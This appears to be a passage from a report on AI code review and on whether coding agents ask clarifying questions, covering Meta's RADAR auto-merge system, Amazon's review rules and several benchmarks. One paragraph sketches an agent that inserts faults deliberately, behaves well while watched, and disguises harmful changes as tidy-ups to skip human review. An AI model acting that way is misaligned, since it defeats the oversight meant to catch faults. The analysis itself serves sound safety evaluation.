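The results depended mostly on which model went last, not on whether the reviewer was a different model from the writer. When Claude went last, 104 or 106 programs passed, and when Codex did, 96 or 98 passed. Codex fixed no more of Claude's programs than Claude did and broke ten more. Xiang and colleagues recommend having Claude review Codex but not the reverse. That advice could go out of date with the next release of either model. A more lasting lesson is that a weak reviewer can break working programs if it is allowed to edit them. In ordinary code review, the author would decide whether to accept each correction, and tests would catch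 some of the bad ones.

Yang and colleagues' benchmark allows a fairer comparison, because it includes a mix of models that were about equally good on their own. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the known bugs. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to 60.8%, while combining reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 59.8%, so mixing the models gave no advantage. However, the combined reviews averaged only about three or four findings, so the agent that merged them may have discarded faults that only one model had noticed. Much of the code also dates from before coding agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model overlooks its own mistakes.

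These results support choosing the strongest available reviewer over choosing one just because it differs from the model that wrote the code. They don't show that having a model review its own code is harmless, and OpenAI's reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in Codex's code than in people's. If two models are equally strong, using one to write and the other to review is a sensible precaution that need not cost more.

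Changing the model also doesn't correct mistakes in the information that every reviewer reads. In one CRBugBench task, from the browser-testing project Selenium, a condition did something different from what a code comment and the PR's description both said it should do, and every model accepted it. To catch the bug, the models would have had to test the code's behaviour instead of relying on the description. Testing would not have helped the shop owner, because her discount function did exactly what her request appeared to say.

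## Meta's system for merging low-risk changes without a human reviewer

OpenAI's and Anthropic's reviewers mostly report faults and leave a person to decide whether to merge the change. Meta's system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), can approve and merge a change with no human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR works and reports on the first half a million changes it reviewed. The paper is by Meta employees, so it is the company's account of its own system.

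Meta's reviewers faced similar pressure to those at the company that doubled its output. In one year, the average size of a change merged by a person grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer produced about 3.1 times as much code (2.06 × 1.51). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

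RADAR takes the safest-looking changes out of this queue. A change generally has to pass every stage of checking, and if it fails one, it goes to a human reviewer as usual. Suppose a coding agent deletes a 40-line function that once resized profile pictures, because nothing in the program seems to use it any more.

### Sorting by author and source

RADAR first separates human-written changes from automated ones, then sorts the automated ones by source. Some come from programs that make one fixed edit in many places, such as replacing an old function name with a new one. Engineers can approve such a program once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the AI reviewer. If an AI model helps write the edits, they may vary from place to place, so each one must pass both checks.

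The deletion in the example comes from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. RACER follows prewritten prompts that Meta calls runbooks, each for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. At the time of the study, it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

RADAR accepts changes only from templates with a good record over the previous 60 days. A template's changes must have caused no production incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. The template must also have produced a minimum number of merged changes, which Adams and colleagues don't disclose. A higher minimum would make a clean record much stronger evidence of a low incident rate. If 3% of a template's changes caused incidents, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 changes without one. Over 1,000 changes, it would have about the same chance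 if only 0.3% caused incidents.

Each template also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which stops one template from flooding the system. At the highest limit, a template could still repeat the same mistake 2,000 times in a day. Meta permanently blocks some templates that have caused incidents.

Simple automatic checks then exclude some code, regardless of who wrote it. RADAR does not merge changes to open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, or code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. The picture function is in none of these groups, so the deletion goes on to the risk score.

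People who write their own changes face different rules. They must have a suitable job or have committed more than ten changes in the past year, and they must have an on-call rotation so that someone is on duty if the code fails. Software engineering interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. RADAR also checks the status of automated tests and looks for blocked files and phrases.

### The risk score

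The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a production incident. Meta (2025) built it from Llama, its own language model. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that Meta trained the model on changes each labeled 0 or 1 for risk. For each new change, the model predicts which digit should follow, and the probability it gives to 1 is the risk score.

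Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping week when some teams stopped merging changes. During one such period in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, and Meta says they had minimal effect on its live software.

RADAR uses the risk score as a percentile. A threshold at the 5th percentile lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk, and one at the 50th percentile lets through the lowest-risk half.

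| Source of the change | Risk threshold | AI review of each change | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed edit by an approved program | None | No | None |
| Agent template, by default | 20th percentile | Yes | None |
| Agent template with an established safety record | 50th percentile | Yes | None |
| Human author | 5th percentile | Yes | After merging, or none |

Agents get looser thresholds than people, probably because a template restricts an agent to one narrow job with a record that Meta can check, whereas a person might be changing anything. If the deletion scores at the 12th percentile, it passes whichever template threshold applies, but at the 35th it would pass only if the template had an established safety record.

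A percentile ranks changes against one another and doesn't measure how dangerous any of them is. If every change at Meta became twice as likely to cause an incident, the safer half would still pass a threshold at the 50th percentile. Groups within Meta can also choose their own settings. One group has relaxed the threshold for automated changes so far that the score has effectively no influence, and the group relies on the AI reviewer instead.

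### The AI reviewer and the final checks

RADAR's AI reviewer decides whether a change is safe enough to merge without a person reading it, whereas the Codex reviewer decides which faults are worth a developer's time. RADAR's reviewer checks each part of the change against a list of safe kinds, such as removing unused code, tidying the layout, adding tests or updating documentation. It also looks for risk signals, including bugs, security holes, slow code, large structural changes and a complexity score of 4 or more. It approves the change only if every part is of a safe kind, there are no risk signals, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

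The model assigns that confidence score itself, so 8 out of 10 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such approvals are correct. Adams and colleagues don't say how often changes at each confidence level turned out badly, which a team would need to know to choose the cut-off.

The reviewing model should recognise the deletion as the removal of unused code. But if a settings file refers to the function by name and the model never opens that file, it might give the deletion 9 out of 10, even though merging it would break profile pictures. The final stage is deterministic validation, which Adams and colleagues mention only briefly. It consists of checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, presumably including tests. If a test loads a profile picture, it should fail and stop the deletion. If no test does, RADAR merges the deletion after a set delay unless a person rejects it first.

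When a human-written change passes, its author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and if the change meets those too, nobody has to review it. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

The shop owner's discount function would probably fail the AI review, because it changes a business rule that needs human judgement. It would then go to a person, who would see code that matched the request. RADAR is best suited to changes meant to keep a program's behaviour the same, where there is less room to misunderstand what somebody wanted.

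### What RADAR merged and how much time it saved

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

The time savings are less clear. Adams and colleagues report that the median time from opening a change to closing it was "over 330%" lower than for human-reviewed changes. A time cannot fall by more than 100%, and they publish no medians in hours or days, so readers have to guess what the figure means. DX reads it as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction about 77%.

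Meta (2022) reported that in early 2021 the median change spent a few hours in review, while the slowest quarter could take up to a day longer. These figures cover only the time in review and predate the recent growth in AI-written code.

Adams and colleagues also report that the median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. This much smaller reduction suggests that most of the time saved came from somewhere else. In the ten-hour example, on DX's reading, a RADAR change takes three hours in total, so it spends at most three hours in review. If that is 35% less than before, the human-reviewed change spent at most 4.6 hours in review, and faster review accounts for at most 1.6 of the seven hours saved. Medians don't subtract this neatly, but the most likely source of the remaining difference is that RADAR's changes are simpler and need less work from their authors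 once opened.

### Why a low incident rate was likely anyway

The same difference between the two groups affects the safety figures. RADAR merges only changes that already look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents than other changes even if its AI reviewer catches no faults.

Adams and colleagues illustrate how large this effect can be with a risk score that might flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 changes cause an incident.

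| | Changes | Changes causing incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 40 | 0.44% |

In this example, a flagged change is about 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one (6 divided by 0.44). The gap comes entirely from sorting the changes into two groups, since nobody has reviewed any code.

The example alone doesn't explain a fiftyfold gap. If RADAR simply took the safer half of all changes, that half would have to contain only two of the 100 incident-causing changes to produce that gap, and Adams and colleagues don't say whether the score is that accurate. But RADAR also excludes templates that caused a recent incident, sensitive code, and any change in which the AI reviewer sees a risk. What remains includes a lot of formatting, documentation and deleted code, which would rarely bring down a website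 whoever reviewed it. The researchers' statistical tests show that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but they can't show how much of it is due to selection.

The revert rate, which is only a rough sign of faults, is less impressive than the incident rate. One possible reason is that Meta built the risk score to predict incidents, not smaller problems. Another is that a mistake in a log message or a test may be worth reverting even if it couldn't cause an incident. Either way, the one-fiftieth figure doesn't measure how often RADAR's changes contain faults.

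Both rates are also hard to interpret because Adams and colleagues calculate them over all 535,290 reviewed changes, not just the 331,720 that RADAR merged. The other 203,570 probably include some that people reviewed and merged, so the rates probably reflect human review in part. They may also include some that nobody merged, which would lower the rates because an unmerged change can't cause an incident. The researchers also don't separate the results by source, so a large number of fixed, mechanical edits could be making the agent-written changes look safer than they are.

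### What the safety record does support

If the aim is to save people's time, though, it may not matter much whether RADAR's incident rate is low because it reviews changes well or because it selects safe ones. Meta doesn't publish its actual incident rate, but suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 ordinary changes causes an incident. At one fiftieth of that rate, RADAR's 331,720 merged changes would have caused about seven incidents, which is the most that even a perfect human reviewer could have prevented. At five minutes per change, reading them all would have taken about 27,600 hours, or nearly 4,000 hours for each incident prevented. If the real rate is anywhere near one in 1,000, people could almost certainly prevent more incidents by spending those hours on riskier code.

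Experts at Meta also examined the incidents among RADAR's changes. They appear to have concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the paper's wording is awkward. As in Datadog's test, hindsight tends to make faults look easier to catch, so this conclusion is more convincing. Still, the experts were judging their own company's system, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were.

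This argument covers only production incidents. Human review also catches faults that make code slower or harder to maintain, and it teaches people how the program works. Adams and colleagues say, based on a network analysis, that the loss of shared knowledge is acceptable so far because RADAR's changes differ from the ones people usually review, but they don't report the analysis's results. They expect that the loss may not stay acceptable as RADAR handles more code.

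Sixty days without an incident would be little evidence that RADAR is safe against an agent that inserts faults on purpose, because such an agent might behave well until it had a reason not to. It could then disguise a harmful change as a harmless tidy-up that meets RADAR's rules for skipping human review. RADAR's other checks might still stop it.

### What a looser threshold and a random trial could show

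Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th during the rollout, which could have provided a better test. If the incident rate had stayed the same while RADAR accepted changes with higher predicted risk, Meta would have had some reason to think its original threshold was stricter than necessary. Adams and colleagues conclude roughly this, saying that the change increased approvals "without degrading safety".

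Their figures don't establish it. They report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes after the threshold moved, but not the share it approved before. They give revert and incident rates only for the whole set of changes, which could hide a sharp increase after the move. Suppose RADAR merged 400,000 changes under the old threshold and four caused incidents, then merged 100,000 under the new one and six did. The combined rate would be only one in 50,000, even though the incident rate had risen sixfold. The researchers also acknowledge that Meta may have changed the AI reviewer, the rules and the mix of templates around the same time.

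Separate figures for each period would be an improvement, but they wouldn't show what human reviewers would have caught. To test that, Meta could have a person review a random half of the changes that RADAR was ready to merge. Random assignment would make the two halves equally risky on average, so if the human-reviewed half had fewer reverts, the reviews would be the likely cause. Meta could also run the trial only on changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which would test the looser threshold directly.

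Incidents would probably be too rare for such a trial to measure. At one incident per 50,000 changes, we would expect three incidents in each half of a 300,000-change trial if human review made no difference. A perfect human reviewer would reduce three to zero, a difference that could easily happen by luck. Reverts and later bug fixes would be better outcomes to measure because they are more common. Researchers could also count the real faults that people reported before merging. This would directly estimate what RADAR lets through, and a much smaller sample might be enough.

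### Extra reviewers for the riskiest changes

Meta has already run a randomized trial of extra review for high-risk changes. Paraspatki and colleagues took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned about half to get an extra reviewer, whom software chose for their experience with the code and its author. A change's author who tried to merge without resolving the risk warning was prompted for a reason and could continue after giving one.

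Changes in the group with extra reviewers received 6.2% more comments and went through 4.9% more versions. Authors abandoned 13% more of them, and 9.6% more finished with a score below the high-risk threshold. The total time to process a change was only 0.45% longer. Because changes were randomly chosen to get the extra reviewer, the new procedure very probably caused these differences.

The trial did not measure incidents, so it is harder to say whether the warning and extra reviewer made the code safer. An author who rewrites a change until its score drops may have removed a real danger, or may only have made the change look more like code that the model scores as low-risk. Authors have an incentive to do the latter, since a lower score clears the warning and removes the need for the extra reviewer. Reviewers spent less than 1% more time actively looking at the code, which is surprisingly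 little for an additional person.

Engineers complained that the software often picked the wrong reviewer, so Meta retrained it to favour people who had recently worked on the same code or with the same author. In a second randomised trial, on 5,372 changes, reviewers spent 10.8% more time viewing changes with the new version, and the recommended reviewers made 9.9% more comments. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold did not change significantly. Better-chosen reviewers seem to read more, but the trials do not show how many faults they prevent.

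### Mandatory senior approval

A company could instead require an experienced engineer to approve all AI-assisted changes, even those that look low-risk. Several news outlets reported in March 2026 that Amazon was adopting such a rule after a series of failures on its shopping site. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, planned to require senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

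Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents until somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. These accounts suggest that Amazon's managers were worried about AI-assisted changes, but they don't confirm that the sign-off rule ever took effect.

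Whatever Amazon decided, the reported rule would be very different from Meta's approach. It would assign reviewers according to who made the change and whether they used AI, so a junior engineer's AI-assisted spelling correction would need a senior reviewer, while a senior engineer's rewrite of the checkout page would not. This makes some sense, because junior engineers are less likely to notice when an agent has gone wrong. But where nearly everyone uses AI, the rule would cover nearly everything that junior and mid-level engineers write. At the output of the company that doubled its productivity, a senior engineer responsible for five colleagues would have to approve about 220 changes a month, or 11 every working day, and would probably approve many of them without reading them carefully. Engineers could also avoid the rule by not disclosing their use of AI.

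NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, describes another measure at Amazon, a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers would need two reviews for each change to those systems. This is closer to Meta's approach because it focuses human review where a fault would do the most damage. It also doesn't require knowing whether AI wrote the code. Amazon says it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an earlier incident in its cloud business, which it attributes to misconfigured access controls, not AI.

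Senior approval might have prevented the incident with the outdated wiki, but only if the senior engineer knew the wiki was wrong. An experienced engineer is more likely to know when a page is wrong than a junior colleague or an AI reviewer reading it. That is a good reason to involve senior engineers in decisions that depend on unwritten knowledge, but a weak reason to have them approve every routine change an agent helped write.

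## Ambig-SWE and whether agents notice that a task is unclear

The agent could have prevented the shop owner's loss by asking whether a $200 order should cost $180 or $190. She could have answered immediately, and no reviewer would have had to guess what she meant. To do this, an agent has to notice that the request is unclear, ask about it, and act on the reply. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested each of these steps on real software projects. The first version dates from February 2025, and a later one added Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested, so the results are now mainly a baseline.

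### Hiding part of a bug report

Ambig-SWE starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that check whether a fix works, and human annotators had judged that each contained enough information to act on. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise every issue so that a reader would understand the general problem but could not solve it. The median summary kept about 16% of the original's words.

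Ambig-SWE then ran coding agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent got the full issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the second, it got only the summary and could not ask questions. In the third, it got the summary and could question a simulated user, GPT-4o, playing the person who had reported the issue. The simulated user had the full issue, the discussion and a list of the files that needed changing. It could answer only from these, and otherwise had to reply that it didn't have the information.

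One of the issues concerned `Header.fromstring`, a method in a Python library for astronomers. The full issue named the method, which failed when it received a file header as bytes (raw data) instead of text. The summary described it only as "a method" that failed on byte input, although its counterpart could handle both bytes and text. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked for the method's name and an example of failing input. The simulated user named `Header.fromstring` and had no example, but said that the input should contain the full header data as bytes. With these answers, the agent could identify the fix, which was to make the method accept bytes as well as text.

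The answer mostly saved the agent a search, since the agent could have found the method by trying the library's methods on bytes. The shop owner's agent could not have found her intention in any file. Ambig-SWE therefore tests whether agents recover many kinds of missing information, only some of which are design intent.

### Noticing the gap

To test whether agents notice missing information, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave each agent either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. They used three prompts. In the neutral prompt, they told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. In the moderate prompt, they told it to check carefully for missing details before starting, and in the strong prompt, they told it that success depended on having all of them. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of full issues on which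 the agent asked a needless question, and the second is the share of summaries on which it asked nothing.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
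| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

Stronger prompts changed how often most models asked questions, but seldom made them better at telling when to ask. Llama went from asking questions on about half of the issues to asking on nearly all of them, whether or not anything was missing. DeepSeek asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with the strong prompt, and it still asked nothing about nearly one in five summaries. The summaries were much shorter and vaguer than the full issues, so the gaps were not subtle.

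An agent that asks no questions may still have noticed that the task is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models answering general questions often recognise an ambiguity without asking about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification about 5% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked less often. If coding agents behave similarly, some of the failures in the table are cases where the agent noticed the ambiguity but didn't ask about it. The three-turn limit also counts against an agent that reads the code before asking.

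An agent can also be right not to ask. In one run, Qwen 3 Coder had only a summary of an issue about how a program should interpret two-digit years. It drew on web standards from memory, decided that the program's existing cut-off was arbitrary, and wrote a correct fix. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' noticing test would still count not asking as a miss. The model may have reasoned well or seen the project's real fix during training.

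### Asking a useful question

For the other two steps, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told agents that the user had hidden details and required the agents to ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder needed a separate phase in which it could only ask questions. To estimate how much each agent learned, the researchers converted the text it had before and after the conversation into two lists of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a bigger difference between the two presumably meant the agent had learned more.

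Qwen 3 Coder scored highest on this measure, at 0.179, but asked an average of six questions per issue. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.171 with four. It tended to search the code first, then ask about behaviour it couldn't work out. DeepSeek-v2 often asked about details it could have read in the code or that the person reporting a bug was unlikely to know. Llama asked the fewest questions and got the least information, partly because its questions were general, such as whether there were any known workarounds.

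The measure gives all new information equal weight. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 scored almost the same (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet then fixed many more issues.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied agents on tasks that could take hundreds of actions. When the goal was clarified at the start, agents had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but clarifying it after 10% of the work gave almost no benefit. Clarifying the inputs helped until about halfway through. Past the midpoint, asking about anything left agents worse off than never asking.

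### Acting on the answer

All six models in Ambig-SWE fixed significantly more issues when they could ask the user questions than when they had only the summary. The largest improvement was 74%, equivalent to going from 23 fixes per 100 issues to 40. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report separate success rates for issues where the agent learned which files to change and issues where it did not. The rates below combine the two.

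| Model | Average questions per issue | Issues fixed after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0 | 62% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 6.0 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 3.8 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.5 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.6 | 5% |

Every model did worse than when it had the full issue from the start. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of its full-issue success rate, which implies that it fixed about 69% of full issues. The other two Claude models reached up to 80% of theirs, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. The simulated user had the full issue and the file list, so agents either failed to ask for what they needed or failed to use it.

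Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which file to change, got the answer, and searched the code for the file anyway. It fixed 52% of the issues where it had learned the file's location and 55% of the others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 60% of issues when it knew the location and 38% when it didn't, but it learned the location in only 9% of cases. Because Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose when to ask, those issues may have differed from the rest.

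### Missing goals, missing constraints and vague terms

When an agent fails on a real project, it is hard to tell whether it asked poor questions or could not navigate the codebase. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore uses 750 small, self-contained programming problems. GPT-4o rewrote each problem in three ways, making 2,250 tasks, and three engineers checked the results. The final column below shows how often GPT-4o wrote a correct program when it could not ask questions. When the request was clear, it succeeded 89% of the time.

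| Gap | Clear request | Request with the gap | GPT-4o's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | Return the sum of all even numbers in a list | Write a function to process a list of integers | 9.8% |
| Missing constraint | Find the shortest palindrome that starts with a given string | Find a palindrome using the given string | 10.4% |
| Vague term | Sort a list of dictionaries by the "id" key | Organise a list of items based on the "id" | 6.7% |

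The drop from 89% to an average of 9% mostly reflects how much Li and colleagues removed. No programmer could tell from "process a list" that somebody wanted the sum of the even numbers. The evidence is also thin for their conclusion that vague terms are the hardest kind of gap. The three percentages match 16, 17 and 11 correct programs out of 164, the size of one of the original problem sets, so the differences could easily be due to chance. When GPT-5-Coder could ask questions, it recovered 94% to 96% of the missing details for every kind of gap.

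Li and colleagues tested eleven agents in conversations of up to five turns. They recorded what share of the missing details each agent recovered and in which turn. Their efficiency measure combines the two by giving each recovered detail a credit that shrinks with every turn:

```
credit = 1 / log2(turn + 1)
```

A detail scores 1 if the agent recovers it in its first turn, about 0.63 in its second, and 0.5 in its third. A detail it never recovers scores 0. The agent's score is the average over all missing details. For example, if four details are missing and the agent recovers two in its first turn and one in its third, but never recovers the fourth, its score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.63. Here are six of the eleven agents.

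| Agent | Missing details recovered | Average turn | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 1.7 | 0.57 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 75% | 1.7 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| Aider with GPT-5 | 40% | 1.6 | 0.29 |

The published scores are approximate because they are calculated by applying the formula to each agent's average turn. An agent that recovers half of the details in its first turn and half in its third should score 0.75, but applying the formula to its average turn of 2 gives 0.63. The true scores are probably somewhat higher, and agents with close scores could change places in the ranking.

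GPT-5 recovered 75% of the details when it ran in Codex but only 40% in Aider, another coding tool. The software around a model seems to affect how well it asks questions, at least in this test.

The efficiency score counts turns rather than questions. GPT-5-Coder did well partly because it put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked them one at a time. Most people would probably prefer one message to three, but a message with ten questions earns the same credit as one with two. Every ClarEval task also leaves something unclear, and the prompt told agents not to guess, so an agent that questioned every request would not be penalized. Ambig-SWE would detect this habit because it also includes complete issues.

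Li and colleagues also measured how many of the key points in the user's intent the models' questions covered. GPT-5-Coder covered 87% in its first reply in one test, but only 53% over a whole conversation in another. They interpret such drops as evidence that conversation is a separate skill. But a conversation includes the first reply, so it should cover at least as much. Differences in set-up or scoring probably explain at least part of the drop.

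### Results from newer models

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed smaller pieces of information. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-contest problems. The gaps fall into ten kinds, including undefined terms, missing units, tie-breaking rules, whether a range includes its endpoints, and how many decimal places to print. One request is for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. Among the six models tested, those that wrote good code were not necessarily good at clarifying. Extra reasoning improved the code but barely helped models find the gaps.

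The same group, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), tested newer models on these problems in *CONTRA*. Recall is the share of the deleted details that a model asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a deleted detail. With simple prompting, GPT-5.5 had a precision of 59% and a recall of 15%. At those rates, for every 100 missing details, it would ask roughly 25 questions, find 15 of the details and guess the other 85 without saying so. Recall was about 16% for Grok 4.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, but the earlier results suggest that a higher one would not have helped much.

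The proposed method, CONTRA, has a model generate many possible questions and then checks whether different answers would change the program's output. For the discount function, a question might be whether the 10% applies to the whole order or only to the part above $100. The model writes three programs for each of the two answers and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. At least two of the three programs for an answer must agree before their output counts. A $200 order produces $180 under one answer and $190 under the other, so CONTRA keeps the question. It would drop a question about what to name a variable, because no output would change.

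With CONTRA, GPT-5.5's recall rose substantially to 37%, while its precision fell to 50%. The model still did not ask about most of the missing details. The method can check only questions that the model has thought of, and writing six programs for each question must take more compute.

*Ask or Assume?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on full software projects. On shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 61.2% as a single agent and 69.4% when a separate agent decided whether information was missing. The system with the separate agent asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The same idea helped less on the small programming problems in *CONTRA*, where it raised average recall across four models from 19% to 24%.

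Some newer models tend to ask too much, and others too little. On the long tasks in *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked too little in 31%. A language model made these judgements. Across all the models, asking too little was more common in failed runs (48%) than overall (26%), although harder tasks could have caused both the failures and the lack of questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had already concluded that prompting would not be enough and that models needed training in when to ask, which *Asking What Matters* (2026) attempts.

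### Gaps that nobody made on purpose

All of these tests use complete requests with part removed, because researchers need to know the right answer. A real issue that was unclear from the start may have no complete version to judge an agent's questions against.

Gaps created by deleting details may be unusually easy for agents to notice. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that annotators had marked as underspecified, and found that the real ones tended to contain more error messages, code snippets, steps for reproducing the problem and half-finished thoughts. Such an issue can look thorough and still omit an essential fact. The shop owner's request also looked complete, so an agent that recognises a vague summary might not have questioned it. However, some real issues are as bare as the artificial ones, including a one-line request for a new way of printing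 a mathematical function.

Li and colleagues had two experts rate 50 ClarEval requests against real questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask for help. The experts rated the two sets about equally natural, at 4.12 and 4.25 out of 5. This suggests that ClarEval's wording is realistic, but not that people leave out the same information when they write their own requests.

Deletion can also make a model's questions look worse than they are. If the researchers deleted one detail and the model asks about another real ambiguity that they overlooked, the question counts as unnecessary. GPT-5.5's true precision could therefore be higher than 59%.

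*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 unclear requests, mostly for private codebases. Experienced engineers wrote the requests, along with hidden lists of what a good solution had to do. As of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra passed between 31% and 34%, and 13 of the 19 models passed no more than 18.9%. The engineers built each task around a point where a leading model had failed, so low scores were likely. The scores also cover everything from correct code to honest reporting, so they don't separately measure whether a model noticed that a request was unclear. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests clarification more directly, by having models build new software for a simulated client.

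### Users who always know the answer

The simulated users in Ambig-SWE and ClarEval are more cooperative than most people. They reply at once, never contradict themselves, and give answers that match the tests. A real developer might take an hour to reply. If the agent keeps working in the meantime, an answer about the goal could arrive after the first tenth of the work, and Gulati and colleagues found that such an answer no longer helps by then. If the agent waits, the person loses some of the speed they wanted from it.

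In other ways, simulated users are less helpful than people. ClarEval's user searches each question for keywords and returns a prepared answer, or tells the agent to follow standard practice if it finds none. In a check of 200 turns, it failed to recognise five of the 89 questions that GPT-4o judged useful. One kind of failure came from unusual wording, such as "data hygiene" instead of missing values. A person would probably have understood and, when they didn't know an answer, could have looked up a fact or tried the software again.

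People also discover what they want by thinking about a question, and may answer wrongly if they haven't thought it through. If the agent had asked the shop owner whether her discount applied "to the order", she might have said yes without seeing the distinction. The agent would then have built the same wrong function, this time with her apparent approval. A question that gave the two prices for a $200 order would have been much harder to misunderstand.

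## Training agents to ask the questions that matter

A clarifying question takes up some of the person's time, but it can prevent a larger loss if the agent would otherwise have guessed wrong. It is worth asking when:

```
P(default is wrong) × cost of rework > cost of answering
```

The default is whatever the agent would build without asking. Suppose the agent has to decide how a program will store customer records. If its default has a 30% chance of being wrong and changing it later would take four hours, the expected loss is 30% of 240 minutes, or 72 minutes, far more than the three minutes the person might need to answer a question. For the date format in a weekly report, the default might have a 2% chance of being wrong and take 30 minutes to change. The expected loss is then only 0.6 minutes, so a three-minute question would waste the person's time.

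An agent therefore shouldn't use the same confidence threshold for every decision. A three-minute question about the customer records is worth asking if the chance of a mistake is above 1.25%, but one about the date format is worth asking only if the chance is above 10%. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule of this kind with alternatives such as fixed confidence thresholds. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, but none of these tasks involved programming.

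The calculation assumes that the answer is right and prevents the mistake. If answers prevented it only half the time, the question about customer records would save an average of 36 minutes of rework instead of 72. A careless answer could replace a correct default with a wrong one. The formula also assumes that somebody notices and repairs a wrong default. The shop owner lost $10 on every $200 order because of her agent's guess, a far greater loss than the few minutes needed to correct the code.

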